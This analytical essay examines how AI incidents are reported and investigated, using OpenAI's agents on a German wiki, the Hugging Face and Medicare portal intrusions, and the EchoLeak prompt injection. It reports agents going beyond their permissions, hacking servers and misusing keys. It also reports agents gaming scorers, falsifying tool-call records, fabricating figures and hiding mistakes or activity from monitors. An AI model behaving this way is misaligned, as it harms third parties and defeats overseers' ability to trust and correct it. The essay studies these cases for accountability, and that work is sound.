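Mandates also seem to change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023), which found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies evidently read the definitions closely, and AI developers will presumably do the same with the definition of "serious".

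**Near misses.** In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that collected only reports of major harm would have missed over 99% of the incidents the hospital could learn from. Yet in other industries, mandatory reporting usually covers only severe harm, and near-miss reporting is mostly voluntary. Writers on incident reporting agree that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. The AI laws also usually require reports only of severe harm, but apart from a few provisions, such as SB 53's public channel, they don't provide for voluntary reporting.

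Individuals who report an incident often need anonymity because they fear retaliation from their employer. Companies that are required to report usually give their names, at least to the regulator, but people disagree about what the regulator should then publish. Confidentiality makes companies more candid and keeps details of unpatched weaknesses from attackers, but it also prevents rival developers from checking whether they have the same fault. Publishing an anonymised summary is a compromise, but it works badly when there are only a handful of developers. If a summary described agents on a German wiki, for example, a reader who follows the news could easily guess which company's agents they were.

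**Protection from liability.** In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Without such protection, a company that expects a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, which would damage both its own investigation and the regulator's. But the family of a man who died after talking to a chatbot may need those records to prove its case. One solution is to protect the report but not the facts in it. The family could then obtain the chat transcript but couldn't use the company's analysis against the company. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing offers narrower protection, since people can still use the report to find other evidence.

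Reporting requirements can multiply when governments settle these questions separately. For American cybersecurity incidents, Wei and Heim count at least 45 requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates. AI developers already face five different deadlines for a first report in Europe and New York alone, counting the Code's four and New York's one.

### Narrow and broad triggers

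Supporters of a narrow trigger worry mainly about the volume of reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If developers had ten serious incidents a year, a rule that included near misses could produce 3,000 reports, or about 12 every working day. Only a small share of these would be important, which is the same problem that makes monitors' flags so hard to review. A narrow rule is also easier to enforce, because a company can dispute whether an agent's behaviour "could have" caused harm more easily than it can deny that somebody died.

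Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, argues for a broad trigger for reporting. He proposes a mandatory American reporting regime limited to extreme threats such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Before releasing an AI system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose such a threat. One claim might be that the system can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, even if it did no harm, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency. The agency could then investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

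Ortega defends this by pointing to nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, which define their incidents clearly in advance and include events that come before harm. His trigger for reporting also depends on how capable the model is. A weak system needs only a simple argument, which few events could undermine. A more capable one needs more safeguards, and the failure of any of them is reportable.

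However, the developer writes the claims that determine what it must report. A company that made few or vague claims would have fewer incidents to report, so an agency would have to review the cases and reject weak ones. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released systems, although he notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. As it stands, the proposal would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because the model responsible had not been released. It would not cover the chatbot death either, because one death is not a threat to national security.

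Each position is more persuasive for some incidents than for others. Harm is a sensible trigger for reporting deaths linked to conversations with an AI, because those conversations can look much like thousands that end safely. For agents, lawmakers could require a report whenever an agent acts without permission on a system outside its developer's control. This trigger requires neither harm nor a judgement about what might have happened, and logs can often show whether such an action occurred. The rule would apply at any stage from training to public release, and it would have covered both the intrusion and the wiki posts.

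Such a rule would still produce many trivial reports, since an agent that opens the wrong public web page arguably meets the condition. Regulators could require immediate notice only when an agent used stolen credentials, changed somebody else's data or got around a restriction, and accept a monthly list of the rest. Allowing an incomplete first report, as is the practice in Europe, would keep early notice from taking much work. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report the wiki posts within days of learning about them, and the AI Office could have asked in spring or early summer whether the agents were using any other message boards.

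## Telling the people affected and the public

After reporting an incident to a regulator, a developer may still have to tell the public, other developers, and the people whose systems or data the incident affected. These groups need different information, and some need it sooner than others.

People affected by an incident need to protect themselves, for example by replacing stolen passwords or closing the security hole an agent used. To do that, they need to know what the agent reached, when and how. They don't need to know why the model behaved as it did, so the developer can warn them long before it finishes investigating.

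Other developers need to know what the behaviour was and what conditions produced it, so they can look for it in their own models. They usually don't need the victim's name. Disclosure can prompt other developers to act quickly, as when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own tests.

The public uses disclosures to judge whether a company controls its models and whether the law should change. For this purpose, a delay of a few days matters less than whether the company publishes an accurate account at all.

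A company that puts everything into one finished document delays urgent warnings until its analysis is complete. OpenAI did this after one of its agents broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026. In another case that spring, it told the public nothing until outsiders had found the evidence.

### The German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. Anyone can edit it, but people had made only about 20 edits in the previous decade. In spring 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing began to use it as a message board. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, drew up a timeline from the report of the researchers who uncovered the activity:

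- On 11 May, agents posted test links on the practice page of another wiki, and on 24 May they started posting lists of links on DseWiki.
- On 2 June, a human moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam.
- From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they found that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they started making backup copies with names that came last.
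- On 22 June the activity stopped, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down. A final burst followed on 1 and 2 July.

The agents shared answers to their tasks, along with tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors, according to Fortune (2026).

Two of the researchers, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, told Reuters that they found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they worked with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen to rebuild the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Published counts range from 15,000 edits to 18,000 posts. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about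 98.5% of nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses. Many other companies also use Azure, so this was weaker evidence of a link to OpenAI than the agents' own statements that they were OpenAI's.

The researchers published their report on Friday 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

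OpenAI gave three reasons for its silence. It told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion and would not have belonged in a report about it. It also said that it followed its usual procedure for security incidents after the intrusion because that event had security consequences for another company, whereas the wiki activity looked like a research finding. Finally, it argued that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, which OpenAI defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

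The first reason explains why the wiki was missing from one report, but not why OpenAI didn't publish another. Security incidents and research findings do differ, as The Next Web accepts, but the moderator was affected either way, having spent part of June deleting the agents' pages. OpenAI could have emailed the site to explain where the posts were coming from. How the company classified the activity also affected what it did, because it had a disclosure procedure for security incidents but none for misalignment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* notes that OpenAI disputed the description of the activity as hacking.

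The Next Web disputes OpenAI's third reason, that no clear standard covered the case, because OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice. But the wiki posts may not have been serious enough for the Code's deadlines to apply, so OpenAI was largely right. The lack of a clear standard was a reason to write one, and OpenAI could also have published without one.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved that disclosure needs to be mandatory.

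Volunteers then looked for similar activity elsewhere. By 10 September, one group had found likely agent posts on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, many had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link the posts on most of the sites to a particular company. Often only the developer can make that link, which is the strongest reason to expect it to warn the people affected.

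Activity that looks harmless can affect more than one party. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and in doing so wrote their queries and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. The university could see the traffic in its log, but the key's owner had no obvious reason to look there.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

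On 16 September, twelve days after the researchers' report, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI had previously disclosed such findings irregularly, and it admitted that it had often waited to disclose them until it could combine several cases or add them to the safety documents for a new model.

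Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose a case can appeal to the company's top leadership.

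OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how significant a case is, and it is willing to publish before it has fixed the behaviour. It sees most value in cases that could help other developers find the same problem, expose weak safeguards or challenge assumptions about how models behave, as quoted in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Staff assign each case to one of three tracks:

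| Track | Type of case | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, usually involving third parties | No fixed date |

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* confirms that OpenAI set no timetable for the last track. Each published report covers what happened, how OpenAI discovered it, any harm it caused and what the company plans to do next.

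The deadlines apply mainly to cases that affect nobody outside OpenAI. The Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the track that has no deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The wiki posts might have too, because they also involved a third party. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it has not promised to. Legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details further.

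### The first six reports

Where OpenAI specified a model's stage in the six cases, the model was unreleased or in training. Details of the cases come from *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) and from accounts in the Financial Express and Indian Express.

1. An unreleased model from the Astra family added instructions to the summaries it used to continue its own work, including directions to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
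2. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, instances of the model wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes from the user, such as mismatched sources.
3. A model that was looking for earnings figures for a California county used an exposed access key without permission, then made up the figures when it still could not find them.
4. In October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user, in one case so that the model could cite its own file as the source for an answer about lakes.
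5. Models in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through OpenAI's internal software repository.
6. In April 2026, agents working together on a workbook uploaded it to public hosting services to share it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

OpenAI appears to have already described the message board from the fifth case in its August report on the Hugging Face intrusion.

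OpenAI took 38 days to publish a report on the first case, which it discovered on 9 August, and 114 days to report on the lake and earnings cases, which it discovered on 25 May. If the new deadlines run from discovery, the report on a minor investigation that began on 9 August would have been due by about 25 August.

OpenAI warns that the six reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". The warning is justified, because the company chose which cases to publish, and a rate can't be calculated from the 27 altered summaries without the total number of summaries examined. If OpenAI publishes twelve reports in the next six months, the increase could be due to worse behaviour, better monitoring or a greater willingness to disclose.

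### Who chooses the cases

The main objection to the framework is that OpenAI decides which of its own failures to disclose to the public. Any employee can ask for disclosure, but ITPro points out that technical staff make the decision. Those staff work for a company that bad publicity can hurt, and an employee who disagrees with their decision can appeal only to executives of the same company. Bores's question about mandatory rules applies here too, because OpenAI can change or abandon a voluntary framework at any time.

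Defenders of the framework can reply that no company could publish every odd output, and that someone who understands the models has to decide which ones matter. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no framework with explicit disclosure standards. He hopes this one will inform shared standards and regulation. The framework is better than waiting for a new model's safety documents.

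OpenAI could answer part of the objection and still decide which cases to disclose. If it published how many cases employees flagged, how many went on each track and how many it decided not to disclose, outsiders could see how selective the reports were. An external auditor could also read a random sample of the undisclosed cases and check whether any should have been public.

Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to the Indian Express. OpenAI says it will work with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators on more objective criteria, and that it is preparing proposals for reporting incidents to the US government.

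The six reports did not include one case that soon became much better known than any of them. By 16 September, OpenAI had known for five weeks that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website with statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026 (the morning of 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI says this happened during internal training and evaluation, and that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. According to the timeline, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.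 It then turned to the Medicare website and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The dispute that followed was mostly about how OpenAI had notified the government.

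The public learned of the breach 98 days after it happened:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 14 |

OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs that it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its monitoring had missed the incident for 55 days, and it then failed to notify the agencies for another 29. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and give them a detailed account, but has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

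Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister for technology, said that incident notices should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report did not meet these requirements. The complaint about timing is clearly fair, but the one about completeness is weaker, at least for fixing the portal. In five paragraphs, OpenAI explained in general terms what the model had done, named the affected page and a file, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

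Sending the email to the wrong place caused further delay. OpenAI used an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff checked that inbox once a day. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and nobody opened it until 2.12 pm the next day. An independent researcher who had found a flaw would normally use this address, and OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", but OpenAI was also responsible for an agent that had already exploited the flaw. An agency that learns of an intrusion has to find out what the intruder did, as well as check and repair the weakness.

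OpenAI had better contacts available. Marles met Sam Altman in California in early September, about three weeks after the company learned of the breach, and says Altman did not mention it.

The government was slow as well. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the company offered a briefing.

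OpenAI apologised on 28 September. It wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to and that it "should have handled our response better". A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, experts called for faster breach reporting, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

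OpenAI later sent notices to more than 100 organisations. A developer notifying that many can't expect to know the right person at each one, and some notices will end up in inboxes that people rarely check. The developer could also send a copy to the national cybersecurity agency, which knows whom to call. If OpenAI had done this in Australia, the Signals Directorate could have known about the Medicare breach five days sooner.

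### When to disclose

Early accounts often contain mistakes. When the government announced the Medicare breach, Marles said the agent's visits to three other government websites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared to be "entirely normal". The documents released in November show that the agent had tried to get non-public data from the institute. This mistake did little damage, but a company that wrongly names a victim, or wrongly tells one that its data is safe, could do real harm.

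Publication can also expose a weakness before its owner has repaired it. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal only one day before OpenAI published its six reports. Including the Medicare case would have shown attackers where to look, so OpenAI had a good reason to leave it out.

The people affected may want to delay publication too. Officials in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They were probably worried partly about embarrassment, but an agency also needs time to check what an intruder took before citizens start asking about it. In the Vanderbilt case, publicity about the log could have led more people to the exposed key.

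These arguments for delaying publication give a developer little reason to delay a private warning. OpenAI could have told Services Australia on 12 August that an agent had broken into the portal, that it did not yet know everything the agent had done, and that more information would follow. If some early findings had turned out to be wrong, the agency might have wasted a few days of work, but it would have had 29 more days to close a hole that anyone else could have found. OpenAI's framework would be stronger with a deadline of a day or two for such warnings, separate from the timetable for publication.

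Other developers also need to hear about an incident early, because their models may already be doing the same thing. OpenAI could have told them in June or July that its agents were exchanging messages through outside websites, without naming the wiki. This would not have exposed a weakness in anyone's server. The risk is commercial, since a rival could leak the information or use it against OpenAI.

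Public disclosure can usually wait until the owner of the affected system has repaired it, but the developer needs to set a deadline in advance, because the developer and the victim may both prefer silence. Waiting also gives outsiders time to publish first. After the wiki researchers did so, OpenAI had to explain the agents' behaviour and its own silence at the same time.

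## Finding out why it happened

Fixing the wrong cause can leave a failure in place. OpenAI repaired its package service in July 2026, but its agents were back on the internet within two days. Responders had worked out how the agents got in, but not why they kept trying. Investigators have to explain both, and they can rarely explain the behaviour from server logs alone.

### Three kinds of cause

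Aviation investigators sort the causes of an accident into levels, from a pilot's slip up to the airline's way of working. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to AI. They divide causes into three groups:

- System factors are choices the developer makes before anyone uses the agent, such as its training data, training method, system prompt and harness. They stay the same from one use to the next, so they can cause a whole class of incidents. The user ratings that helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic are an example.
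- Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use, including the task, the tools and the information the agent reads. A customer-service agent might give generic advice because a limit on requests has cut it off from the customer's order history.
- Cognitive errors are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The label describes what the agent visibly does, and doesn't imply that it thinks like a person.

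A coding agent that adds payments to a website could make any of the four cognitive errors. It might overlook existing payment code (observation) or fail to understand that a subscription bills the customer repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own form for card numbers when a safer one exists (decision) or leave out error handling (action).

Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain because system and contextual factors produce them. "The agent misunderstood" is an incomplete explanation until investigators find out what made the misunderstanding likely. The categories can overlap. A badly designed reward, for example, is part of the system but also defines a task. Ezell and colleagues suggest classifying such a factor wherever it best helps investigators find a fix.

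### The records that test each cause

The categories only generate hypotheses. To test them, an investigator needs several records:

- The system prompt and the user's prompt show what limits the agent had.
- Emails, web pages and tool results show whether something misled it.
- Its reasoning text, which many models write before they act, can show whether it noticed a limit.
- Tool calls show what it did and what errors it met.
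- Permissions show what it could reach, and whether the task required that access.
- The model's version and settings allow a rerun, and a log of changes can show whether a recent update introduced the problem.

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant already on the market. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The table covers each possible cause separately.

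| Possible cause | What is public | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: harness | It neither filtered out the instructions nor stopped the data from leaving | Design of the filters and log of later changes |
| Contextual: information | Attackers could put text in an inbox that Copilot read | The email and everything else the model read |
| Contextual: tools | Copilot could reach confidential data | Its permissions, compared with what the task needed |
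| Cognitive: understanding | Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a user's request | Reasoning text |
| Cognitive: decision | Copilot may have recognised the text as malicious and complied anyway | Reasoning text |

The two cognitive errors need different repairs. If Copilot could not distinguish the email's instructions from the user's, Microsoft could mark outside text more clearly. If Copilot recognised that the instructions came from the email and still followed them, clearer marking would help little, and the model would need more training or less access. Without the reasoning text, outsiders can't tell which error occurred, or whether Microsoft's repair removed the cause or only blocked one version of the attack.

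These records often contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues recommend putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the complete log for investigators. They recommend keeping the complete log longer than usual if the agent handles purchases or financial decisions.

### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model's score stands in for what the developer wants. The model can sometimes earn a high score without doing what the developer wants, in a way the task's designers did not intend. This is called reward hacking.

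OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion gives an example from training. An agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a weakness that gave it access to the hidden original, copied the code into its answer and received a reward, which reinforced this behavior.

It is hard to distinguish a hack from a clever shortcut. Most of the cheating that OpenAI sees is finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. A customer who wants a bug fixed may be glad if an agent looks there, but a test of whether a model can write an attack doesn't measure that ability if the model looks up the answer.

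Broken tasks make the problem worse. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and set its update time to a particular value. The interface didn't allow this, so the agent explored its surroundings, gained administrator access to its machine and changed the time directly. It received a reward for this. An agent that stopped and reported that the task was impossible would presumably have received none.

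OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning text from the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Cheating had increased over those runs. Out-of-bounds probing, in which an agent tests parts of the infrastructure unrelated to its task, had also increased in one of them. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same during that run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that were not meant to have it, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which taught agents that working together is beneficial.

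The explanation is plausible, but the rising rate does not prove that the rewards caused it. The model was presumably also becoming more capable, and a more capable agent will find more weaknesses even if it doesn't search harder for them. OpenAI's graph of the probing also covers only part of one training run.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR researchers wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both accounts begin with ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves the attack worked.

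According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Some of the unsolved tasks may only be very hard. But METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of all the tasks, or about 270 to 360, are impossible to solve in the intended way. That estimate may be too high, but if it is right, models had obtained correct answers to at least 70 impossible tasks, presumably by cheating, and the number of unsolved tasks understates how much of the test was broken.

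OpenAI also found that agents' participation in the message board could rise with their reasoning budget. It had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow, to measure the most its models could do. Longer runs may only have given agents more time to find the board. A rate per hour of running time would show whether agents also became more likely to go out of bounds as they continued.

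One cause was the agents' mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

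In Ezell and colleagues' framework, this was an error of understanding, and it led to much of what followed. The agents spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked, to deceive it, or to alter the records they thought it would read. They searched Hugging Face largely for clues about the scorer. If they had known that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, many would probably have finished before the break-in on 11 July.

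Reward hacking explains why an agent would cheat on its own task, but it doesn't easily explain why some agents put their own success at risk for others. METR found agents running experiments that could crash their own runs, or setting up scripts that would report on the scorer only after the agents themselves had shut down. Some had already seen their flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. Others wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". One OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training on collaboration could have produced this tendency, but METR was not allowed to investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

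The presence of other agents probably drew more agents into the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% joined it. But these agents had already gone out of bounds to use the board, so the figure does not show what a typical agent would do.

### What the investigators had access to

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

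OpenAI had limited the dates under investigation, and its agreement with the investigators covered seven questions. One of these, which OpenAI itself requested, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. This was a reasonable question, and the test had contributed. However, investigators who can examine the test but not the training will find more causes in the test.

The two accounts agree on the main events and differ on some important points.

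**The agents' aims.** OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding or stealing solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model judged that about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and roughly 30% in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since 89 of the 100 agents showed some interest in solutions or transcripts. It still affects the fix, because moving the answers to a safer place would not have stopped agents that already had their flags.

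OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate the records of tool calls affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had made the record show a command or result that differed from what happened on the machine. These findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave METR. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a monitor that relies on such a record could miss a more careful falsification.

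The accounts largely agree that agents often planned to fool automated checks but seldom wrote about evading humans. In one exception, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics.

### A badly configured test or a misaligned model

OpenAI calls the intrusion "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This description combines two explanations that call for different fixes. If the main cause was a badly configured test, OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks, separate the agents properly and keep using the model. If the model had acquired a habit of going beyond what it was allowed to do, it would probably do so again wherever a task was broken, including on a customer's computer.

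There is good evidence that the test conditions contributed to the incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 of them used the main board, usually after receiving an impossible task. All of them shared a package service that did not keep their activity separate. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the harness and system prompt from its coding product could cut the rate at which agents compromised outside infrastructure by more than 99%. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, which may not have been the main one involved in the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated that model.

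But the agents' instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, so refusal was possible under the same conditions. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that had thought of warning a human and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

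The same behaviour also appeared outside the test. Neither the agent that changed the time of a social media post nor an agent that tried to break into the package service in May was doing a hacking task. The second agent did it because it could not open the files for a spreadsheet. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. The July intrusion can therefore fairly be called an "outlier" in scale, but the behaviour behind it was less unusual.

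The most likely explanation is that bad configuration helped to produce the misalignment. Broken tasks during training gave agents a reason to go out of bounds, and rewards reinforced this behaviour. ExploitGym then gave the trained model many more broken tasks, along with hacking tools and other agents to help. If this is right, repairing the test would remove what prompted the behaviour there, but would not remove the model's tendency to go out of bounds.

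In Anthropic's intrusions, the prompts wrongly told the models that they were offline, so a model could reasonably mistake a real company for its fictional target. That is a strong reason to blame the environment, at least until a model sees evidence that the target is real. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it saw such evidence. Many of OpenAI's agents did not make this mistake about Hugging Face and continued anyway, so their error was in what they decided to do.

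A controlled experiment could separate the explanations better than more reading of transcripts. OpenAI could return to a copy of the model saved early in training, repair the broken training tasks, and train it again. It could then give the original and the retrained model the same mixture of solvable and impossible tasks, many times, in a sealed environment:

- If both models went out of bounds equally often on impossible tasks, the rewards from broken training tasks would not explain the behaviour, and the test conditions would be a better candidate.
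- If the original did so much more often, its training would be an important cause.
- If the original also did so on solvable tasks, the habit would not depend on broken tasks at all.

The July data are only a weak substitute. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the internal model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal model may have been more inclined to attack, but the shares also depend on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched and how long it let them run.

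According to The Decoder, METR had already proposed investigating whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's review of its training runs begins to answer the question about reinforcement, but nobody outside the company has checked it.

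### How far to trust the evidence

Much of the evidence about causes comes from reasoning text, which Ezell and colleagues warn does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. They also cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking led some to hide the behaviour. The agents in July wrote openly about their cheating, and METR found no sign that they had doctored their reasoning to fool the scorer. This makes the text more credible as a record of their plans, but it is weaker evidence of causes, since an agent that writes "peers doing it" might have continued without any peers. Investigators could test that by removing the other agents' messages and rerunning the task.

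Rerunning a task may not reproduce the behaviour, because a model's output is partly random. A behaviour that appears in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of 20 reruns. An investigator also needs the same model version, settings, harness and tools. For the July intrusion, this would mean recreating a board on which each agent's actions depended on what hundreds of others had written, and even a faithful copy could develop differently.

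The investigators could read only a small part of the material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One instance's summary of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was deceptive. A second instance, asked to review the summary, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change. METR did not catch Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have.

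The logs also had gaps. METR estimates that its transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board, because agents' machines sometimes reset and some transcripts ended early. Actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to work out when each one happened. One gap concerns the end of the attack, at about 1.30 am on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped, or whether they would otherwise have succeeded in fooling the scorer.

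A company can also influence the findings through what it shares. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

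OpenAI supplied more data when the investigators asked for it, and this changed the results. During its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided nearly everything from agents that had used the main board, and METR discovered only then that some of these agents had successfully falsified their own records.

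## Turning an incident into a test of behaviour

Once investigators have a likely explanation for an incident, they can check it by putting a model into a similar situation many times and counting how often it misbehaves. After a repair, they can repeat the test to see whether the misbehaviour has become rarer. OpenAI calls these tests incident-derived evaluations. They start from a failure that has already happened, so nobody has to argue that it is possible.

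### Building the test

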